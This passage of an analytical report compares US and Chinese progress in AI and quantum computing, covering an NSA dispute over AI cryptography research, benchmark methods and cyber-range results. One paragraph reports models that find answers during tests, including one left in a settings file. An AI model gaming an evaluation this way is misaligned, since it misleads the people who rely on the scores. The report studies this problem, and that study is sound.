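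In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They promised to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, although they had previously expected the move to take several years. They did not mention a pause, but they pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and they cited an argument against slowing it down. It is reasonable to suspect that they and the NSA disagreed.

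The NSA's denial, which Barrett reported on 8 December, conflicts with reports in The New York Times, Reuters and Axios, whose unnamed sources may overlap. A denial that the NSA is slowing AI would not rule out a narrower request, since a company could stop one line of cryptographic research and still develop its models at full speed.

### Should the research slow down?

The two companies cited an argument by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. Writing in Fortune that week, she supported careful disclosure of weaknesses but opposed slowing the research that finds them. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not prevent adversaries from making them and would give defenders less warning of which systems to replace.

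The 2026 findings support her first point, since researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within a few months. A third company with a similar model probably could too. According to one of the sources in Geo News, the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months by early December, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern general ability, so a Chinese laboratory with a good enough model would still have to look for weaknesses, and might need a lot of computing power to find one.

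The best argument for a pause is that the research could be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the American work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Stealing a method would be faster than discovering it independently, and a laboratory that has paused its research has less to steal. The argument is weaker if laboratories can protect a few findings well, because restricting access to those findings then seems better than giving up the search for others. If they can't, continued research could help China before it helps anyone else.

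The NSA is apparently considering rules that would outlast any pause. Sources cited by Geo News say the agency may require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, ask to see significant code-breaking findings first, and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI. The agency has shared the proposals with companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

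The legal basis for a compulsory government first look at private discoveries is not obvious. Neither the classification order nor the Invention Secrecy Act fits a private discovery for which nobody seeks a patent. Export controls could restrict which employees hear about a finding, but they do not generally stop an American from publishing one. In the 1990s, when the government tried to use them against encryption software, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules as a restriction on speech and won in two courts before the government relaxed them. A compulsory first look would probably need a new law, or companies willing to accept it as a condition of working with the government.

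The NSA has tried voluntary review of papers before. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers send their papers to the agency before publication, though they would not have to follow its advice. Some cryptographers did so. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper on cipher design by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Voluntary review could keep a paper secret only if everyone who saw it accepted the agency's judgement.

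OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees what and when. Castro (2026), writing for a technology think tank, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

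A clearance requirement could also drive away some of the best people for this work. American AI companies employ many foreign specialists, and one source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might lose the right to see their own discoveries if these were classified. The companies would have to seek exemptions or assign the research only to American staff.

How far to trust the NSA with a first look depends partly on whether it already knew about the weaknesses. Soghoian argues that if the agency had found them earlier and kept them for its own use, it could have spared the country a rushed and expensive migration by disclosing them. He offers no evidence that it did know. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws that its agencies find. Soghoian thinks this process is tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it covers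 attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to have a say.

### Secret reviews of unreleased models

The US government's interest extends beyond cryptography to AI. Its framework for reviewing AI models before release, in place since August 2026, is mostly classified. The voluntary accord that companies signed with the White House in September 2026, which led to deadlines for hiring outside auditors, is much more public.

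VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", but doesn't name the models or his sources. It isn't clear whether all this happened under the August framework, or what would happen to a company that refused to comply.

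There are good reasons to keep parts of a review secret. An adversary might learn from a published test for code-breaking ability which abilities the NSA worries about, and a company would not want rivals to read an assessment of its next model. VandeHei regards the NSA's involvement as smart and proactive. But if the standard itself is secret, outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally to every company, or whether they hold models back for safety or other reasons. Secrecy also makes the lead harder to judge from releases, since a company that seems to have fallen behind may be waiting for permission to release its model.

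### Two older cryptographic secrets

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, came up with the idea of public-key encryption. He had read a wartime report from Bell Labs about a telephone system in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the person who had added it could subtract it. Ellis realised that the recipient of a coded message could similarly help encrypt it. He could prove that this was possible but had no practical way to do it.

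In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found one that was essentially the RSA system. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

GCHQ's exclusive knowledge did not last long. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, along with a method like Williamson's, in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA in 1977. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the idea and less than four years ahead on RSA, which came to protect much of the internet. It did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

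GCHQ seems to have gained little from the secrecy. Computers of the early 1970s were too slow to make the method convenient, and the agency does not appear to have used it widely before outsiders published it. The academics received the credit, and RSA's inventors got an American patent and founded a company. For the last twenty years of secrecy, anyone could read about the methods in a textbook, and the only secret left was that GCHQ had discovered them first.

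In 1974, IBM researchers were designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977. They discovered an attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages with small, chosen differences and studies how those differences carry through to the output. With enough pairs, patterns emerge that reveal information about the key. IBM changed the design to resist the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the reason secret.

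Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990, about sixteen years later. They found that DES withstood it surprisingly well, but that apparently minor changes to the design would have made it much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about the attack all along. He explained that publishing their reasons would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

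This secret had clearer benefits. DES protected its users from an attack they had never heard of, and the NSA presumably had years to use that attack against foreign ciphers, though nobody outside the agency can say how often it did. The secrecy also did harm. Because IBM would not explain its design, critics suspected for years that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness. Designers elsewhere, who didn't know what to guard against, kept producing vulnerable ciphers, such as FEAL, which the Japanese company NTT introduced in 1987.

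Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the 1970s, which probably helps explain why IBM's secret lasted so long. A secret about encryption would be unlikely to last sixteen years now, when several companies have models that can do original mathematics. IBM could also build the defence into DES before anyone else adopted the cipher. The post-quantum standards already provide a defence against the weaknesses of 2026, but most organisations have yet to implement them. To protect these organisations in the same way, the secret would have to last until they finish migrating, which for most will probably be later than mid-2027, the date Anthropic and OpenAI have set for themselves.

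## How is the lead in AI measured on released models?

Because so much is restricted, outsiders measure the lead in AI mainly by testing the models that companies have released. Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models from about one month to a year behind the best American ones. CNAS, in a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, gave a range of 3 to 12 months. The estimates differ partly because researchers test different abilities and convert test scores into months in different ways. Their tests don't cover unreleased models.

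### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. A score of 74% means little by itself, since it depends on how hard the tasks are. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with this by estimating test takers' ability and question difficulty together.

CAISI (2026) used a version of IRT to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested at that point. The method treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model i solves task j is

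σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e, or about 2.7.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Tasks that only the strongest models solve get high difficulty values, and models that solve difficult tasks get high ability values. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so adding more mathematics tests would not give mathematics more weight.

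CAISI scores models' ability in points, and every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. In May 2026 it put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point gap is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 12.5 (3^2.3) times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time (12.5 to 1).

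The same gap in ability can produce a large or small difference in success rates, depending on how hard the task is. If DeepSeek solves a task 10% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 58% success rate, 48 percentage points higher. If DeepSeek solves it 97% of the time, GPT-5.5's lead is less than three points. Easy tests make unequal models look alike. On the three mathematics competitions in CAISI's suite, DeepSeek scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100%.

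Each of the two ratings has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the errors are independent, the true gap is probably between 420 and 500 points, and the odds differ by a factor of 10 to 16. These margins don't show how much the gap would change with different tests. NIST, of which CAISI is part, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy across all similar questions, but even the broader measure doesn't cover other kinds of questions.

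CAISI uses release dates to convert the lead to months. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months. CAISI also compares trends, as its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes more fully. For each country, it keeps only models that beat every earlier model from that country. It plots their abilities against their release dates and fits a straight line, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to work through problems in writing before answering. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines.

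GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and performed about as well as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts the lag at six months. A country's lag drops when one of its companies releases a strong model and grows again as foreign rivals release theirs, so estimates depend on when researchers make them. The difference between the two evaluations therefore doesn't establish that China gained two months on the United States.

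These lags show how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimates both for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. On one index, the model was about five months behind. But the analyst expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 11 months after its April release, a forecast that depends on Chinese progress continuing at its recent rate.

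### The Epoch Capabilities Index

CAISI needs results on individual tasks, which companies and other testers often don't publish. Epoch AI instead uses overall benchmark scores. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes how Epoch's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), puts around 40 benchmarks on a single scale. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but any two benchmarks can be compared if enough models have been tested on both, or if other benchmarks link them through shared models.

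For each benchmark, the index estimates a difficulty D and a slope s. A model of ability C should score σ(s(C − D)), so D is the ability that earns a score of 50%. The slope shows how sharply scores rise as models improve. CAISI leaves out the slope, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Epoch's version is more flexible, but Epoch has to estimate more quantities from less detailed data.

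Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The data run to December 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 152 and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 145.

Later scores suggest the lag stayed within that range. In scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, reached 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November, five months earlier. For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from published test results. That score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models put the lag at six months.

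Epoch's scores are very uncertain. Its range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, from below GPT-5 to above the central estimate for GPT-5.5. Much of this uncertainty is probably shared across models, since nearly all the recent ranges extend much further up than down. If so, the differences between models are more certain than their individual scores.

Epoch also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models resembles but doesn't match the gap between the countries. For example, Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service, while OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss. Epoch estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about three months in October 2025 and by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

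The four-month gap amounts to eight points on the index. Epoch compares that to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Points therefore don't convert to months at a fixed rate. The top score rises in jumps, so a follower can look four or eight months behind depending on which jump it has just matched.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute gives a wider range for the lag of open models, four to eight months, based on other groups' data.

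### Arena ratings and the 2.7% gap

Arena is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings with a formula much like CAISI's, except that the opponent's rating takes the place of the task's difficulty. The chance that model A beats model B is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's rating minus B's.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, and that models from the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

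The 2.7% lead was 39 rating points. By the formula, a model with that lead has a 56% chance of winning a comparison, against 50% for equal models. This is a small advantage, but the 2.7% figure doesn't show that, because it comes from dividing 39 by a rating of about 1,450 on a scale with an arbitrary zero point. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would rise to almost 9%, though in both cases each model would win exactly as often as before.

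A model that wins only 56% of votes may also be much better than its rival at hard work. Many people ask questions that both models can answer well and then vote on tone, length or layout. They may not notice which of two long technical answers contains an error. The voting scale and CAISI's scale use nearly the same units, so their results can be compared. A 39-point lead multiplies the odds of winning a vote by 1.25, while CAISI found that GPT-5.5's odds of completing a task were 12.5 times DeepSeek's.

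Arena is still useful for measuring which models' answers people like. If Chinese models are almost as pleasant to use and much cheaper, they may spread widely even while they lag on the hardest tasks.

### How the choice of tests changes the answer

The choice of tests can change an estimate of the lead by months, as it did for DeepSeek V4. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. CAISI used its own suite of tests and estimated the lag at eight months. In CAISI's ratings, Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of V4, so it had roughly three times V4's odds of solving a task.

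DeepSeek made a more modest claim for V4 than its test results suggested. The company's technical report, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, put the model about three to six months behind the frontier.

Much of the disagreement comes from three of CAISI's nine tests. V4 solved 32% of a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. V4 scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract puzzles, and 44% to 78% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The gap was smaller on a popular test of repairing software, where V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%.

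The same thing happened when CAISI tested an earlier Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93% against 92%), but lower on the other (84% against 92%) and on a set of cybersecurity challenges (40% against 74%).

Moonshot reported its own results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long texts. The results support the claim that K3 was close to the frontier in coding, and scaling01 places it at the frontier in one specialised task, writing efficient code for AI chips.

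Independent indexes also depend on the choice of tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks using its own weights, and scaling01 calculates that coding and agent tasks made up 58% of the total in July. On this index, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 on Epoch's. The trend line for one of the two indexes had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, while the trend line for the other showed no overtaking.

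The analyst prefers Epoch's index for measuring general ability and the Artificial Analysis index for everyday usefulness. That seems broadly right, though Epoch's index also depends on which benchmarks people have built and run. Neither index is the true measure of "capability". A business choosing a model for routine coding should probably care more about the smaller gap, and a government worried about cyberattacks should look at cyber tests.

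Whether a test's questions are public or private seems to affect the measured lead more than the test's subject does. A May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks compared those with public questions to those whose owners keep the questions private. For each new score, such as 40% or 45%, the researchers measured the time from when a closed model first reached it to when an open model did. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such marks in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

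By this method, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open models made little difference to recent results. The gap was smallest around January 2025 and then grew on both kinds of benchmark.

The most obvious explanation is contamination, meaning that benchmark questions got into the models' training data. Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble a public test without copying its questions. American companies can also do both, but the difference between public and private results suggests that developers of open models benefit more.

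Contamination may account for only part of the four-month difference. Researchers who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer. These hosts sometimes run models badly, which would make open models look worse on private tests. Some closed models may also have an advantage on these tests, since OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark.

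### CAISI's unpublished tests

A held-out benchmark, whose questions the owner keeps private, protects against contamination. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on two such benchmarks. It built one, PortBench, itself, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation supplied the other, a set of abstract puzzles. V4 did relatively badly on both.

However, outsiders can't check whether PortBench's tasks are clear, whether its scoring is fair, or whether the benchmark happens to suit American models. CAISI's evaluation gives an average for each benchmark but not the results for each task, so other researchers can't recalculate its ratings either.

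Keeping questions out of training data also doesn't prevent every kind of leak. CAISI distinguishes contaminated training data from cases in which a model finds the solution during the test. A model might search the internet or look through the history of the code it is supposed to repair. CAISI once discovered that models had found an answer to a hacking challenge that someone had accidentally left in a settings file. If a test is secret, only its owner can look for such mistakes.

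CAISI may also have a political stake in the result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre "likely has its own political agenda", and contrasts its report of a widening gap with the Artificial Analysis index, which showed a fairly constant one. There is some basis for this suspicion, since CAISI's mission statement, as copied on Longterm Wiki, includes representing American interests abroad and working "to ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

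It is less clear which result would suit such an agency. An eight-month lag could support the claim that American chip controls are working, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued about V4. A two-month lag could support a call for stricter controls. CAISI also published findings that favoured the Chinese models. V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and GLM-5.2 resisted attempts to hijack it better than other open-weight models did.

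CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which would have prevented it from dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well. It ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing the company's own score on a science test. These are good precautions against choosing favourable results and against technical errors, but outsiders have to trust CAISI's word that it chose the benchmarks in advance, and a test chosen in advance can still be biased. CAISI has promised to describe PortBench in more detail.

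Evidence for a large gap also comes from outside the secret tests. The hacking challenges come from a public platform, and V4 trailed on them by as much as it did on PortBench. However, CAISI estimated V4's score on the challenges from part of the set.

Test settings can also affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a special instruction from Z.ai, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower. It also gave models equal budgets of tokens, the pieces of text that they read and write. This fairly measures how efficiently models use text, but DeepSeek charges far less per token than its American rivals. Equal budgets of money would let DeepSeek's models work for much longer, and might narrow the gap.

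Even a held-out test is not completely private. CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on its own servers, so the developer never sees the questions. To test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it sends the questions to cloud services. Unless contracts or technical safeguards prevent it, a company could keep the questions and train on them later. This contamination would favour the closed American models.

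### Cyber tests since July 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cyber tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found open models four to seven months behind closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 separate tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on these tasks. CAISI had found the same match on its own cyber tests. The two agencies work together, so AISI's result isn't fully independent confirmation, but it makes it less likely that CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 came from one biased test.

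The other kind of test used a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and because a model that stops partway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

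A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Models have to turn each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

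The difference was largest at the most serious level, where an attacker can run any code on the target's machine. K3 never reached that level, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended network if someone gave it initial access.

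The agencies called these results preliminary, and their overall cyber rating for K3 is based on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so they compared K3 with versions the public can't use. That is the right comparison for judging what a developer or government could do with a model, but it overstates what an ordinary criminal could get from the American ones. Because the agencies didn't name the top American models, outsiders can't use their release dates to convert the gap into months.

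By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity-only version of its index. Epoch AI's September test of whether models could understand photographs of furniture assembly showed a lag of about seven months. Developers are unlikely to have focused on furniture assembly, so this is some evidence that the lag extends beyond the subjects that governments worry about.

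AISI's next comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), tested Moonshot's October model on three new ranges with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, which put it about four months behind. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model by then, and neither model completed the hardest range.

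This catch-up was faster than scaling01's forecast implied. The analyst had expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview, an earlier model, only in March 2027. The forecast could still be right, because it concerned general ability and AISI tested only cyber skills, but forecasts from trend lines deserve less confidence than the measured lags.

The estimate of 90 days that circulated during the dispute over cryptography research is therefore at the low end of the estimates for cyber skills. It is closer to Artificial Analysis' estimates of general ability. *Artificial Analysis' State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights (2025)* had already put the American lead at less than three months in mid-2025. None of these tests measures whether a model can discover new mathematics for breaking encryption.

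### From 3% to nine months

In October 2026, the state-run newspaper China Daily reported that the gap between the best US and Chinese models had fallen to "around 3 percent". The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives figures of 9% in May and 6% in June. The latest drop followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September.

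China Daily doesn't explain how Bloomberg Intelligence calculated the percentage. If it is based on average test scores, the gap will tend to shrink as both countries' models approach full marks, even if the lag in months stays the same. In the earlier example, a model with 12.5 times the odds of success was less than three percentage points ahead on an easy task. A 3% gap could therefore exist alongside a lag of many months, though it could also reflect real catching up.

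In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says the lag narrowed from two or three years to two or three months after DeepSeek's breakthrough. But Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese state research academy, still sees weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 furthest behind in roughly the same areas, so the Chinese and American accounts conflict less than their headline figures do.

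Later in October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the top American model. DeepSeek came second in the firm's cybersecurity ranking, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of six or seven months. One possible reason is that safeguards make American models refuse some hacking tasks, which would lower their scores when the public versions are tested.

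A month later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months" because of export controls, problems with domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. This warning is about the future, so it doesn't contradict a smaller lag now. Nine months is also only a month more than the lag CAISI had measured in May.

The estimates of a lead shorter than two or three months come mostly from everyday tasks, tests that developers chose, or expert opinion. Harder and less familiar tests usually show a lead of four to ten months, and they are better evidence about the abilities that make a lead dangerous or strategically valuable.

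| Measure | Date | Gap | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, US and China | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Models from 2026; differences between subjects |
| Arena votes, in Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | 39 points, or 2.7% | Whether answers are correct; any lag in months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 8 months | Price; task-by-task results that outsiders could check |
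| DeepSeek's chosen tests, V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 2 months | Tests on which V4 did badly |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Closed Chinese models |
| 17 benchmarks, open and closed models | May 2026 | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones | Possible faults in how hosts ran open models |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber | Price; later models |
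| scaling01, Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Differences in how hard the tests are |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Many tests that K3 had not yet taken |
| AISI, open models on cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Other subjects; networks with active defenders |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 on ExploitBench | July 2026 | 32%, against 76% for top US models | Names and dates of the US models; any lag in months |
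| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% | Any lag in months |
| Epoch AI, open models on cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Other subjects |
| Ahmed, Chinese models | November 2026 | Up to 9 months | The present gap, since this is a forecast |
| AISI, Kimi K3.1 Pro on cyber ranges | December 2026 | About 4 months | Other subjects; Anthropic's strongest model |

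## How is the lead in quantum computing measured?

Quantum computers are harder to compare than AI models, which anyone can test on the same task. Few quantum computers exist, their designs differ greatly, and none can yet do the code-breaking or chemistry that would make a lead valuable. Outsiders rely mostly on what the builders publish about their own machines.

### Counting qubits and counting errors

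Headlines usually give the number of physical qubits. On that measure, China's Tianyan-504, with 504 superconducting qubits, beats Google's Willow, which has 105. Atom Computing, an American company that uses neutral atoms, says it has built systems with more than 1,200 qubits, which would put it ahead of both (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). But the makers of Tianyan-504 have not published its error rates, and Ivezic (2026), in *China's Quantum Computing Hardware*, a survey by a quantum security consultant, dismisses qubit counts without error rates as marketing.

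The most important errors are usually those in two-qubit gates, operations that make the state of one qubit depend on another. If each gate fails with probability ε, a circuit of N gates runs without any failure with probability

(1 − ε)ᴺ

which falls to one half when N is about 0.69/ε.

Ransford, Allman and colleagues (2025), in *Helios*, measured an error rate of 0.079% per two-qubit gate on Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine of that name. At that rate, half of all runs would get through about 880 gates without an error. China's Hanyuan-1, a neutral-atom machine, has 100 qubits and an error rate of 2%, so half its runs would fail within about 34 gates. Helios can therefore run circuits about 25 times as long with almost the same number of qubits. Real runs do somewhat worse than these estimates, because errors also occur while qubits are idle and when the machine reads them out.

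Experimenters can go further by repeating a circuit and extracting the answer from the statistics. Aaronson credits Google, Quantinuum and QuEra with circuits of several thousand operations. No amount of repetition would let circuits of that size break RSA-2048, the version of RSA with keys about 600 digits long. That takes about a billion Toffoli gates, which are especially resource-intensive operations on three qubits.

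### Logical qubits and what they can do

In the surface code, the most mature method of error correction, physical qubits sit in a square grid and interact only with their neighbours. The size of the grid sets the code's distance, d. A logical qubit of distance d usually takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits and can correct any (d − 1)/2 simultaneous errors. A distance-3 logical qubit therefore takes 17 physical qubits and can correct one error, while a distance-7 logical qubit takes 97 and can correct three.

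Each time the distance goes up by two, the logical error rate is divided by a factor called Λ (lambda). If Λ is below 1, adding qubits makes the logical qubit worse. Google's Willow reached a Λ of 2.14 at distance 7 in December 2024. Zuchongzhi 3.2, from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), reached 1.40 a year later.

The difference between a Λ of 2.14 and one of 1.40 greatly affects how many physical qubits a reliable logical qubit needs. Willow's logical qubit made about one error in every thousand rounds of checking. Craig Gidney, who has produced several of the main estimates for breaking RSA, wrote under Aaronson's post that he would declare victory over sceptics at around one error per trillion logical operations, a rate roughly a billion times lower than Willow's. He put the chance that some group gets there before 2030 at over 90%. If Λ stayed at 2.14, a distance-7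 qubit would have to grow to distance 63 to reach that rate, using about 7,900 physical qubits. At 1.40, it would need distance 131 and about 34,300 physical qubits. Builders will presumably try to raise Λ by reducing physical errors before they build grids that large.

Counts of logical qubits can mislead as well. Quantinuum has shown 48 error-corrected logical qubits on Helios, using only about two physical qubits for each. It can do this because any ion in the machine can interact with any other, which allows much more compact codes than a grid does. But the logical gates have an error rate of around one in 10,000, only about eight times lower than that of the physical gates. Quantinuum has also shown 94 "error-detected" logical qubits, for which the code detects errors but cannot correct them. Experimenters discard the faulty runs, which in a long calculation would be nearly all of them.

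A machine must also compute with its logical qubits without breaking their error protection. In December 2026, USTC published the first full set of basic logical gates on superconducting surface-code qubits. *我国学者在量子纠错领域达到关键里程碑* (王, 2026) reports average fidelities of 85.4% and 84.6% for the two single-qubit gates and 64.3% for the two-qubit gate. The logical gates are therefore much less reliable than the physical gates they are built from. Zhu Xiaobo, one of the project's leaders, said that physical errors would have to fall by about half before larger codes improved all three logical gates. An ordinary computer can also efficiently simulate any circuit made only of these gates. Shor's algorithm needs at least one other kind of gate, which the team lists among its next steps.

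Speed matters too, and the most accurate machines are often slow. A superconducting processor can check a surface code for errors in about a millionth of a second, while trapped ions typically take about a thousandth. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), from a group in Sydney, describes a design that would factor an RSA-2048 number in eight hours with a million superconducting qubits. With a million trapped ions, factoring it would take up to three months, even at an error rate ten times lower. At that speed, an intelligence agency might break only four keys a year and would have to choose its targets carefully.

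The table gives leading results by country, mostly from Ivezic's comparison. A dash means that the comparison has no figure.

| Machine or group | Published | Physical qubits | Two-qubit gate error | Best logical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Willow (US) | December 2024 | 105 | About 0.3% | Distance 7, Λ = 2.14 |
| Quantinuum, Helios (US and UK) | November 2025 | 98 | 0.079% | 48 error-corrected qubits, gate error near 0.01% |
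| QuEra and Harvard (US) | 2025 | Up to 500 | — | 96 logical qubits, errors falling as codes grow |
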